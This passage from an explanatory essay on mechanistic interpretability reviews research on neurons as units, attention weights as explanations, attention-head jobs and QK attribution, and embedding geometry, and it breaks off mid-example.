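Older image networks also provide some evidence against using neurons as units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand. AlexNet dates from 2012, and the InceptionV1 result suggests that old architectures may be a poor guide to new ones. Even so, the finding makes it unlikely that neurons are the best units in every network.

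The two sides may also be partly right about different places in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. The stream needs much more compression. In the largest Gemma 3 model, for example, 1.33 million neurons all read from and write to a stream with only a few thousand dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved.

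If Linsefors is right, a researcher could interpret every neuron and still be misled by meaningless connections between them, because the neurons' directions overlap in the residual stream. Turner and colleagues, who still regard neurons as polysemantic, expect the same problem even with a perfect set of features.

### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Neurons could be useful units even if the 90 percent figure turns out to be too high. As inneratom-ai points out, the research organisation Transluce had already published work on neuron circuits in November 2025. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features can. Around 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers also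 traced a circuit that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

This weakens the practical case for sparse autoencoders, whose main attraction was short descriptions that use only a few active units. If descriptions using neurons are about as short, researchers can avoid training a second network and adding its reconstruction error. An autoencoder might still be worth training for a concept that no small group of neurons captures.

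Several critics think the excitement about neurons exceeds what anyone can explain. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considers the essay little more than a hunch, which leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but it could be that low even if most neurons are readable, because someone can know what every part responds to without knowing how the parts work together. Verb agreement and state capitals are much simpler tasks than writing a program or deciding whether to refuse a request.

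To make a model get even a simple fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers could tell what each one contributed, but no single neuron held the answer. Explaining the answer would require describing the whole group and how the neurons' contributions combine.

Neurons have also helped with some harder questions. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearning", or training a model to lose hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. They also found that adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Both results are useful, though neither requires a full account of how the model produces its answers.

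Such an account would also have to include attention. A perfect description of a neuron at the last word of the spider prompt would not explain how attention heads selected the information about "spins" and "webs" that reaches it.

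## What attention weights do and do not explain

Suppose a model is completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and at the last word one attention head puts most of its weight on "webs". This does not by itself show that the model answered "8" because of "webs". Attention weights are easy to misread this way because they are positive, add up to 1, and each correspond to a word.

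The conclusion follows only if the vector at "webs" still mostly represents that word, even though earlier layers may have added information from "animal" and "spins" to it. The size of a weight also has to measure how much that position influences the output. And a very different set of weights should not give the same answer, since then it would hardly matter where the head attended.

### The 2019 dispute

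Researchers first debated whether attention weights explain predictions in models much simpler than today's. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

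Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier rates the review as almost certainly negative and puts a high attention weight on "waste". In their view, this weight explains the prediction only if "waste" was responsible for it. They therefore expected attention weights to agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights to lead to different predictions.

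The attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's input) and with the effect of deleting each word. Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement, is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews it averaged 0.37 for gradients and 0.3 for deletions. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1 for both. Gradients and deletions generally agreed much better with each other than with the attention weights.

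Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling them changed the prediction for the "waste" review by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that kept the prediction within 0.01 of the original but differed as much as possible from the original weights, and the difference was often close to the largest their measure allows. For the "waste" review, they could shift the attention to "was". In records of diabetic patients, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words indicate the diagnosis.

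Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention weights show which vectors matter to the rest of the network, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, zeroing the highest weight changed the decision for only about 9 to 14 percent of documents.

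That could simply mean several sentences supported the same decision. A comparison of rankings is harder to explain that way. Serrano and Smith removed vectors one by one until the decision changed, starting with either the highest attention weights or the highest gradients. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order took fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

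In models that did not mix information between words, attention weights were about as good a guide as gradients, or better. Jain and Wallace found something similar: without mixing, the agreement between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that a BiLSTM's vector for a word such as "waste" also contains information about the words around it. Transformers should have the same problem, because each attention layer mixes information between positions.

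Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention offers one explanation among several, so finding another does not make that one false.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all, by training versions with equal weights on every word. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960, so it is not surprising that changing the weights has little effect on a task like that. On diabetes records, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

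Next, they trained a second complete model to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 and the original scored 0.902, although their attention weights were nearly as different as possible. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that very different attention weights can produce similar predictions.

But the rival's weights were worse in another way. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes every word in isolation, and trained it to do the same task. Its F1 scores were:

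| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the original model's attention weights were a much better guide than the rival model's, so they clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show that attending to those words caused the original model's predictions. On film reviews, the rival model made nearly the same predictions even though its weights were a poor guide.

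The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which matches what the model did. They think attention can still provide plausible explanations. They accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results and caution against looking for the one faithful explanation in the weights.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that this debate mostly concerned classifiers with a single attention layer. A transformer has many layers of heads, so the weights of any one head probably explain even less, but the weights of all the heads together can be informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns how to combine weights from different heads to predict the effect of removing part of the input. The method does about as well as others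 that need far more computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar approach to a model that reasons about images.

These results make attention weights useful for prediction, but only after ablations have shown which heads to trust. Naim and Asher (2024) go further in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, arguing that the formal arguments against attention weights are mistaken and that the effective part of the weights has a causal role in tasks that depend on context.

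### Matching brackets with almost any attention pattern

The 2019 papers relied on experiments, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides some theory for transformers on a much simpler task, continuing strings of balanced brackets, known as Dyck languages. For example, "[()]" is balanced and "([)]" is not. After "[()", the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because "(" is already closed.

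A programmer would match brackets with a stack, a list of the brackets still open. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to work like a stack by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. If every successful network worked this way, people could read the algorithm from the attention pattern.

Wen and colleagues show that a network has many other options. They consider a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Inserting pairs of "()" earlier in the string doesn't change the correct closing bracket. But if each pair added something to the second layer's attention output, enough pairs would outweigh everything else in it, and the network could no longer identify the correct closing bracket. To work on strings of any length, the network must therefore make the contributions of matched brackets cancel. Under mild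 assumptions, Wen and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary, and that it is the only one the attention must meet if the later layers are suitable.

The condition leaves a lot of freedom because it applies to the weights and value vectors together. Even equal weights on all positions can satisfy it. Suppose each opening bracket has a value vector exactly opposite to its partner's. In "[()", the vectors for "(" and ")" cancel, leaving the one for "[", which the MLP can use to predict "]". The attention pattern would be the same for every string of that length.

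Networks also learn varied solutions in practice. Wen and colleagues trained small networks from 40 random starting points, and all chose the right closing bracket at least 97 percent of the time. They compared the networks' attention patterns on the same string by summing the squared differences. The average difference was 2.20 for networks with information about word order and 2.27 for those without it, not far below the 2.85 for purely random patterns. Most patterns did not look like a stack. Restricting the first layer to a simple fixed form reduced the average to 0.24, so the variety depends heavily on the architecture.

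A network that masters the task need not have a more readable attention pattern, because the solution with equal weights works at any length. The networks in the study did noticeably worse on strings about 16 times as long as those in training. When the researchers trained networks to satisfy the balance condition more closely, those networks did better on long strings, though nothing in that training favoured a stack.

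Inspecting a single weight matrix is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers can share any one chosen matrix and still compute different functions. The proof establishes that such pairs exist, but not how often training produces them.

These results show that we cannot infer a network's algorithm from a single attention pattern or matrix. Readable patterns do sometimes emerge, and explanations that combine several parts may still work. For example, the solution with equal weights is easy to understand when we also look at the value vectors.

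### Why one score per word is not enough

Another option is to ignore the attention weights and measure how each word affects the output. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, run a model on many versions of a text with some words removed, then give each word a score. Taken as predictions, the scores describe an additive model:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w(t₁) + … + w(tₙ)

Here F might be the log odds that a review is positive, b is a constant, and w(t) is the score of word t. If "perfect" has a score of 1.5, each occurrence adds 1.5 to F.

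Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer without information about word order cannot compute such a function, apart from trivial cases. Their proof uses a text that consists of "perfect" repeated k times. Every position starts with the same embedding, so every position has the same key and the same value v. All the attention scores equal some number s, and each weight is

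exp(s) / (k × exp(s)) = 1/k

When a text repeats "perfect" k times, the head adds up k copies of the value vector v, each multiplied by 1/k, and gets v. The MLP then receives the same input for every k, and so does the next layer. Leemann and colleagues repeat this argument for each layer to show that the final output is the same for one "perfect" as for ten. An additive model would add the score w("perfect") for each repetition, so its output could stay the same only if that score were zero.

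The strict impossibility applies only to a simplified transformer. Real transformers have information about word order and could in principle use it to compute k and undo the averaging, although Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size could not do this for every possible text. Many models also place a special token at the start, which creates another gap in the proof. This token's share of the attention shrinks as the text grows, so later layers can use it to compute the text's length. The bracket-matching solution with equal weights needs a start token for this reason.

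The experiments suggest that real models have the same difficulty. Leemann and colleagues trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts in which every word had a true additive score. When they repeated the word "perfect", the models' outputs stayed almost constant, while a plain fully connected network learned the additive rule fairly well. SHAP overrated "perfect" in short texts and underrated it in long ones.

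They propose giving each word two scores, a value v and an importance s:

F = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

In one film review, "the" had a positive value but such low importance that other words easily outweighed it. When the researchers removed up to ten words from a text, the model that assigned these two scores predicted the change in output with up to 70 percent less squared error than the next best method. SHAP ranked words by importance about as well. A single score per word can therefore help find the words that matter, but it is a poor guide to how much the output will change when several are missing.

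### Weight times value

Position j contributes aᵢⱼ W_O vⱼ to an attention head's output at position i, which is the attention weight aᵢⱼ times the vector W_O vⱼ. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of this product in BERT. Many of BERT's heads put large weights on a marker that separates two passages, but the vectors there are short. The larger the weight on the marker, the shorter its vector tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the marker contributes little to the heads' output.

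Returning to the spider prompt, suppose a head at "is" puts 90 percent of its weight on "The" and 10 percent on "webs", and that its vectors have only two dimensions:

| Word | Weight | Vector (W_O v) | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.45) | 0.45 |
| webs | 0.1 | (6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.60 |

"Webs" gets a ninth of the attention weight that "The" gets but contributes a third more, because its vector is 12 times as long. Differences this large do occur in real models, such as in one of BERT's heads, where the longest vector was about 13 times the length of the shortest. Even so, "webs" has no effect on the answer through the head in our example if the later layers that produce "8" respond only to the second coordinate.

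## Computation spread across many attention heads

A researcher who has the attention weights and value vectors of one head can work out what that head added to the residual stream. But a large model may have thousands of heads. Going through them one at a time would explain the model's behaviour only if every head had one job and every job belonged to one head, where a job is a rule for where to attend and what to copy from there. Four difficulties can get in the way:

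| Difficulty | Why describing heads one at a time fails |
|---|---|
| One head has several jobs | A description based on one task misses what the head does on other text |
| Several heads share one job | Each head accounts for only part of the effect |
| A layer has more jobs than heads (attention superposition) | The jobs overlap across heads, so no single head shows any of them cleanly |
| A job is irreducibly high-rank | The head does only one thing, but the rule for it has no short description |

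The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. A rank-1 QK circuit computes one number at the attending position and one at the position it might attend to, then multiplies them. A head with queries and keys of length 128 can add together as many as 128 such products. Splitting or grouping heads might solve the other three difficulties, but neither helps with a computation that needs most of those products at once.

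### One head with three jobs

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for examining what an attention head does across a large sample of text. The paper applies it to an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was already known to help the model track line width. At a newline, this head attends to the previous newline. The tool showed that, in other text, the head also attends from "776" back to "1" when the tokenizer splits 1776, and from "ability" back to "interpret" when the tokenizer splits "interpretability".

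These three behaviours could be examples of one rule, such as "attend to the earlier part of the same unit". To check, Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the head's queries, keys and outputs, and found that each formed three separate clusters, one per behaviour. They use this method only to generate hypotheses, because directions with a lot of variation may not affect attention. They have not yet tried a stronger test, which would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and together reproduce the original.

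An attention head can do three unrelated jobs without superposition, although a neuron with three unrelated jobs would be a sign of it. A head's output often has 64 or 128 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for separate jobs. For example, if a head writes (1, 0) when it finds a year and (0, 1) when it finds a newline, a later layer can tell the two apart from that head's output alone. A neuron that responds to cats and cars adds a multiple of the same vector for both, so later layers need other neurons to tell them apart, and the features are in superposition. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether their head also involves superposition.

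There is causal evidence that a single attention head can carry out several independent computations. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) cites a study in which researchers could switch such computations on or off by intervening along individual directions in the head's weights.

Someone who knows a head's jobs may still be unable to predict what it does. The features that drove the head's attention for individual years suggested a simple rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, and they do not know why. The rule is wrong for only 13 of the 1,000 years, but the individual examples gave no hint of these exceptions.

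### One job, many heads and too many paths

Different heads also handle different parts of a task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", a good model predicts "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name has appeared twice, others use that information to suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Several heads do similar work in parallel, and later heads depend on the output of earlier ones.

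This dependence creates an enormous number of possible routes. At each layer, information can pass through one head or skip the attention altogether. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that gives 33 choices per layer and

33³² ≈ 4 × 10⁴⁸

paths from the bottom to the top. This ignores the MLPs and the choice of which token each head attends to. Most of these paths must carry almost nothing, but nobody can find the important ones by listing them all.

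Researchers often avoid the problem by adding all the paths together. An attribution graph shows how active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Many such graphs use transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer with sparse features. To connect features at different positions, researchers freeze the attention weights, which makes attention linear. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) acknowledges that freezing them hides how features affect where heads attend. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses frozen attention.

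Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, report that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts. They instead train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and trace influence only between neighbouring layers. Information can pass through at most one head in each such step, so a chain with one feature per layer requires checking 33 routes at each of 32 steps, or 1,056 in total. The longer paths still exist, but the features at each layer represent the combined result of everything before them.

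They can then calculate how much each head contributes to a connection, which they call its head loading. For a source feature with strength f and direction u at position j, and a target feature with strength g and direction w at position i, the loading of a head is

aᵢⱼ × f × g × (w · W_O W_V u)

The first factor in a head's loading is its attention weight, and the last measures how strongly its OV circuit maps the source feature to the target feature. A head therefore gets a high loading only if it attends to the right position and copies relevant information from it.

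Placing features at every layer makes influence through the MLPs nonlinear, whereas transcoders keep it linear. The calculated contributions may therefore be hard to interpret or apply only to the prompt at hand. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until unexplained error terms dominated the graph. They chose to place features at every layer, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In one of their examples, error terms hid how the model determined which answer was correct.

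Another approach is to follow only the strongest branches. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) work backwards from the output, dividing the credit for each component's contribution among the earlier components that fed it. At each head, they separate contributions to the query, the key and the value. When they list paths, they drop any branch whose credit falls below a small threshold. On 100 prompts like the one about Mary and John, they checked three connections that earlier interventions had established. The expected type of head appeared in at least 95 percent of the traces, with a median rank of third or better.

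Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, even when Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to remove the task. The heads known to matter received much less credit on those prompts. A large contribution can therefore be a constant background effect, and comparing prompts with and without the task helps to identify it.

### Why a head attends where it does

Head loadings show which heads carried the information, but not why they attended to one word over another. To explain that, Kamath and colleagues use what they call QK attribution. It begins by writing the residual stream at the query position i and the key position j as sums of features:

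xᵢ = Σₐ fₐ uₐ + rᵢ

xⱼ = Σᵦ gᵦ uᵦ + rⱼ

Here the u's are feature directions, the f's and g's are their strengths at the two positions, and each r is whatever the features leave out, including a constant bias. The head's score is q · k / √d, with q = W_Q xᵢ and k = W_K xⱼ. Substituting the sums and multiplying out gives

score = (1/√d) Σₐ Σᵦ fₐ gᵦ (uₐᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K uᵦ) + terms with rᵢ or rⱼ

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 terms, and researchers can sort them by size and examine the largest. The sum is exact if they hold layer normalisation fixed. Models that encode word order by rotating queries and keys need a version of the formula that depends on position.

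Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An ordinary attribution graph shows a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, which indicates little more than that the model copied the name.

QK attribution shows how the model found "Sally". First, heads at "Sally" attend to the "Aunt" before it, because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads record at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". Later, heads at the final "Aunt" attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

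To test this, the researchers chose heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of where those heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The intervention did not change the information available for copying, so this is strong evidence that the features direct attention on this prompt.

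The number of heads also shows how widely the model spreads even this simple job. The number seems to be high partly because of self-repair, in which later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When the researchers froze the other heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows what it means for a job to have a rank above 1. At the second "Mary", the score for attending to "Sue" has two main sources. The table gives the pattern with invented numbers:

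| Feature at second "Mary" | "Sue" follows "Mary" | "Sue" is part of an aunt's or uncle's name |
|---|---|---|
| The word is "Mary" | 2 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

In a rank-1 table, every entry is a row number times a column number. For both 2s to appear, all four of these numbers must be nonzero, but then the other two entries could not be zero. The pattern therefore needs at least two independent comparisons. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, because other pairs of features also contribute, including a general tendency to attend to names.

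Kamath and colleagues' most surprising case is the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answers "Yes", and it answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". They found no clear evidence of the expected method, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question.

In both versions, information from "banana" reached the colour word, but through different heads. Concordance heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" because the features for the two match, and their output marks the property as plausible. Discordance heads attend from "red" to "banana" because the features do not match, and their output marks the statement as discordant. A graph that added all the heads together would hide this difference, because much of the answer depends on which heads attend.

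In the "yellow" prompt, the researchers then weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention from the concordance heads fell, attention from the discordance heads rose, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of only one of these heads also changed the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" required a stronger intervention than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

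The same heads seem to help check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", features at "23" that represent numbers five apart interact with "5", and the concordance heads attend more. When "6" replaces "5", the discordance heads attend more instead. The model may also compute the colour or the sum elsewhere, since a lack of clear evidence for a step does not rule it out. But the interventions make it likely that the model can check an answer without first producing one.

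### Whether models have more jobs than heads

Attention superposition requires a layer to have more jobs than heads, with the jobs overlapping. Heads can also share a job without superposition. For example, if four heads do the same job as a safeguard against failure, the layer has fewer jobs than heads.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs of computation spread across heads in an 18-layer model. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer, in which each feature could use its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. A version that limited each feature to one head usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and it attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection. In another experiment, a sparse autoencoder trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as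 many active features as separate autoencoders for each layer, which suggests that some computations extend across layers.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a different replacement for a layer's attention heads, made of many small units. In the small model Pythia-160M, they replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 units. They then counted how many of the original heads were needed to account for 90 percent of each unit. About half of the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, and another quarter needed three or more.

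Jermyn and colleagues became more confident in attention superposition, both across heads and across layers. But *HeadVis*, which Jermyn also co-wrote, says that there is still no confirmed example in a real language model. These positions are compatible because the earlier experiments show only that, on average, descriptions fit better when they can draw on several heads. The better fit could also occur if heads share jobs without running out of room, and a replacement network can split or merge jobs in ways the original does not. Parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's weights, also provides evidence that components span several heads, but it leaves the same uncertainty.

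Researchers can build superposition on purpose, as in a toy model cited by He and colleagues, where five jobs share two heads. Luger and colleagues doubt that existing toy models capture what happens in real heads, and want to find a behaviour that looks obscure in each head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The line-breaking heads are not an example, because each is understandable by itself. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, have since made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which lets many more people join the search.

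### Jobs without a short description

Even if researchers find the right units, some may be hard to describe. The main candidate for such a unit is a head in Haiku that helps answer multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues found that it attends to an option when a "correct answer" feature is active there. They could change the model's answer by moving this feature to another option.

On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found the same head operating in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. Its OV circuit always copies the content the head attends to. Its QK circuit seems to match "relevant content" with "about to produce that content", but the features differ between the two settings. These features point in nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights bring them close together. Principal component analysis showed one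 continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

Their best guess is that the head has a single high-rank job. They are not fully convinced, partly because the description is too vague to test. Almost any copying could count as "relevant content". The rule about years was precise enough to test, and it failed at 1987.

Another head follows a more precise rule, but that rule explains only part of its behavior. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi instead of Modrić, although of the two, only Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attends to things that do not belong. To test this, they generated 185 sentences that list five cities and place them all in one country, although one is elsewhere. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

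In the residual stream, before the head's weights act on them, countries and their own cities have a cosine similarity of 0.17, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Luger and colleagues compared each country's query with the keys of cities after subtracting averages. The mean similarity was −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head therefore turns a positive relation into a negative one, which they call same-set suppression.

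In real text, the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, so "a" stood for something Zambian. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But when they replaced it with other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so being a different country explains only part of the original 0.87. Some of the head's other examples did not involve places at all.

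Other work suggests that at least parts of a head's rule can be simple. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares keys that match a query in one chosen respect with keys that do not, and keeps the directions that account for the difference. In Llama 3.1-8B, where each head's queries have 128 dimensions, categories such as fruit or animals each needed one dimension. In a task that required recalling which box held an object such as jam, the heads used the order of the boxes, which took two or three dimensions, and the object's identity, which took nine or ten.

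Swapping both kinds of information between two boxes moved most of the attention from one to the other. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. For categories, the swap moved only some of the attention, so the head was also using something else. The method finds only properties that a researcher thinks to look for, so it can underestimate how complicated a head is.

Researchers have needed more dimensions to reproduce everything a head does. Jermyn et al. could not match attention patterns well with a reasonable number of rank-1 comparisons. He et al. got much worse results when they gave their units' queries and keys fewer dimensions than those of the original heads. Most of the replacements also let each unit write in only one direction, so a head that copies many different words becomes many separate units, even though "copy the word that came next last time" describes them all.

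### Competition between words and signals between heads

QK attribution explains a single attention score, but the softmax computes each attention weight from all the scores. Suppose a head gives "spins" a score of 3 and "the" a score of 1. The weight on "spins" is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. If the text also contains "webs" with a score of 5, the weight on "spins" falls to about 0.12, even though its score and the feature pairs behind it have not changed.

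A head could use this competition to follow a rule such as "attend to a name if there is one, and otherwise to a noun" by giving names higher scores. Luger and colleagues point out that studying one pair of positions at a time cannot reveal such rules. Nobody knows how common they are. Kamath and colleagues can calculate both positive and negative attributions for every position, but they still have to search by hand for the ones that matter.

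*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a method that accounts for the competition between positions for attention. It uses singular value decomposition to break a head's QK matrix into rank-1 comparisons, each with one direction for the query and one for the key. A candidate signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions. ACC++ removes the most influential signals one by one, recalculating the softmax over all positions each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the heads that produced those signals.

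The method assumes that these directions correspond to features the model uses, and Franco, Loughridge and Crovella offer some support for this. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and a head that had to attend when one particular feature was paired with another. The head's main directions lined up with those two features, and they prove that this should happen under fairly general conditions. But directions from a singular value decomposition are always perpendicular, so several features can line up with them only if the features are nearly perpendicular too. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they confirmed the theory's prediction that a few directions account for most of an attention score. They could not check whether the directions match these models' true features, because those features are unknown.

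ACC++ typically produces circuits two to ten times smaller than its predecessor's. For prompts like the one about Mary and John, it also shows that one head in GPT-2 small finds the right name in different ways depending on the name's position. When the name to copy comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", the head receives a signal that marks the second item in a pair. When the name comes first, the head receives more general signals about sentence structure. A list of the heads in the circuit would not show this difference.

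An automated procedure found interpretable descriptions for 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. A description counted as interpretable if it fit examples where the signal was strong significantly more often than it fit random ones, which is a fairly weak requirement. ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP to send a signal, so when a head depends on an MLP, that part of the explanation stops at the MLP.

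## What the geometry of embeddings can and cannot show

Some of the findings about attention heads began with geometry, such as the three clusters that pointed to one head's three functions. Representational geometry is the set of distances, angles, directions, clusters and curved shapes that a model's internal vectors form. Researchers often call all of these vectors embeddings, not only the ones at the input. Two models with very different geometry can give identical answers, so a geometric pattern does not by itself explain what a model does.

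### What the measurements ask

The most common measurement is cosine similarity:

cosine(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It asks whether two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, and is 0 when they are perpendicular.

Principal components describe a whole cloud of vectors. One subtracts the mean x̄ from each of the n vectors and computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

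The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along one of them. The vectors vary most along the components with the largest eigenvalues.

Effective dimension asks how many directions share that variation. A standard formula is the participation ratio:

effective dimension = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

If three eigenvalues are equal, the result is 3. If they are 98, 1 and 1, it is about 1.04.

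To compare two layers or two models, researchers often use linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). The rows of X and Y hold the vectors that the two models produce for the same inputs, minus their averages, and

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the cosine similarity between two tables, each of which lists the dot products of all pairs of inputs in one model. It asks whether the models arrange the inputs in the same way, even if their vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

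None of these formulas includes the model's output or the weights that read the vectors.

### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

Much work on geometry assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three versions of it:

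- Subspace: pairs of words that differ in one concept differ in the same direction. "Queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- Measurement: a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, can read off the concept, such as whether the next word will be French.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves others alone, for instance by switching the output from English to French.

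Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add the version of the hypothesis that superposition relies on, in which an activation is a sum of feature directions. They argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not necessarily support another. None of the versions involves angles or lengths, yet researchers often use cosines as evidence for them.

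### Different angles, same answers

Suppose that a model ends two prompts with the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which its output matrix W turns into logits. Their cosine is 0.99 / 1.01, or about 0.98. Now multiply every final vector h by

A = diag(0.1, 1)

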